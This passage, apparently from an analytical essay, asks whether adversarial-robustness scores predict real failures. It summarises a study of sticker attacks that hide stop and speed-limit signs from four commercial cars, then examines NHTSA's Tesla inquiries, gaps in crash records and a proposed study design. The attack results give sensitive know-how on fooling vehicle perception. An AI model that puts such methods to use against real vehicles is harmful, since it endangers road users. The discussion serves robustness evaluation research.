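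In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from leading brands in the American market. They chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that use stickers to stop a car from recognising a sign. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using publicly available networks. They tried two versions of each attack on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, testing each car only on the signs it could recognise. They ran each of the resulting 30 combinations three times.

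| Attack | Success on unfamiliar networks, original paper | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The published success rates did not even predict which attacks would work better. FTE, which had by far the highest published rate, never worked, while one version of RP2, which had the lowest, worked every time. Two successes are too few to establish a new ranking, but these results give developers no reason to trust the published one.

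The low average also obscures a serious weakness in one car, which accounted for both successes. Two of the six attack versions hid a stop sign from that car in all three runs, although none hid a speed-limit sign from it.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the attacks mostly failed because commercial cars keep signs in memory after recognising them. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack on such a car has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could recognise it, because the car stores the sign after recognising it once.

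Suppose a car has $n$ independent chances to recognise a sign and the attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each. The sign then stays hidden with probability

$$p^n$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, this is 35%, although a test that averages over images would give 90%. When Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored earlier attacks to account for this memory, the success rates of some fell from roughly 50–90% to at most 6.6%, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

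The memory mechanism is real, but it does not explain the results on the four cars well. The attacks fooled only one car, which does remember signs, and never fooled the only car without such a memory. This is the opposite of what one would expect if memory were the main obstacle. However, 24 of the 30 combinations involved cars with a memory, so even if memory made no difference, both successes would fall among those 24 by chance about 63% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence either way. The attacks may have mostly failed because the cars' networks differed too much from the ones used to design the stickers.

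The tests took place at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in bright afternoon sun. At that speed, a car gets many more images of each sign than in normal traffic, so the success rate might differ on the road. The researchers staged every attack themselves, so the 6.67% figure is not an estimate of how often anyone attacks a car.

These results resemble the disagreement between offline and online driving tests. A network can fail on most altered images while the car still responds correctly, because other software combines the network's outputs over time. A robustness score for the network alone can therefore greatly overestimate the danger to the car.

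### What incident records leave out

Investigators often cannot determine why a system failed. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, and the petitioner supported the claim with three links to video footage. A car might speed because it misread a sign, relied on an outdated map, or lacked data showing that the school was open. Tests that alter images of signs would cover only the first cause.

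The public sees even less of the crash data than investigators do. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash for which Tesla redacted parts of the data it gave the regulator. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem with federal crash records. Software can be engaged during a crash without having caused it, and outside researchers without the redacted data have little chance of matching the crash to a failing test input.

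Calculating an error rate also requires the number of inputs. Suppose Teslas had driven a billion miles with FSD on. If 1% of those miles were in poor visibility, nine crashes would mean one crash per 1.1 million such miles. If 10% were, the rate would be one per 11 million. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would give the total but not the share driven in glare or fog.

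Even a reliable crash rate would be hard to compare with a robustness score, which counts errors per image. A car that records 20 images a second at 30 mph collects 2.4 billion images in a million miles. Its network could misread many thousands of them without causing a crash, as long as the errors were brief or the driver corrected them.

Most of those errors leave no record. When a driver brakes in time, for example, there is no crash to report. Records can therefore make a rare kind of error look more common than a frequent one. Suppose glare causes 100 serious errors and misread speed-limit signs cause 10,000. If half of the glare errors and one in 1,000 of the sign errors are reported, the records would contain 50 glare errors and 10 sign errors.

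Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

The same problem weakens the evidence about attacks. If a phishing page gets past a detector, the victim may never learn why, and nobody will record it in an incident database as an adversarial example. The absence of such entries shows that gradient-based attacks have not caused many recognised harms, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody has used them.

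### Scores before release and errors afterwards

A direct test of the link would compare a system's robustness, measured before release, with its errors in use afterwards. None of the studies and investigations described so far does this.

Google's eye-screening system comes closest, but the measurements are of accuracy, not robustness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested Google's approach on 25,326 gradable images from Thailand's national screening programme. The test therefore excluded ungradable photographs, which later caused trouble in the clinics.

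*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients screened in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening cases, in line with the laboratory accuracy of over 90% that MIT Technology Review had reported. Unlike crash records, the study's data included the number of patients the system had assessed and the errors that nobody in the clinic had noticed, which researchers could count because retina specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

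A robustness study could use the same design. Before the screening began, researchers would record how often blur, darkness and small adversarial changes altered the system's answer. To test Claim 1, they would check afterwards whether the photographs the system misclassified showed the same problems. Testing Claim 3, that the scores rank models correctly for use, would require running several models on the same patients' photographs. The extra cost would be small because the same specialists' diagnoses could be used to check every model.

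NHTSA's visibility inquiry could eventually provide a rougher comparison for cars. The agency has asked Tesla for its test results in poor visibility, the mileage, and video from the crashes. If the tests predate the crashes, investigators could check whether FSD had already failed in similar glare or fog. But with only nine crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about half the observed rate to nearly twice it, even if the mileage were known exactly.
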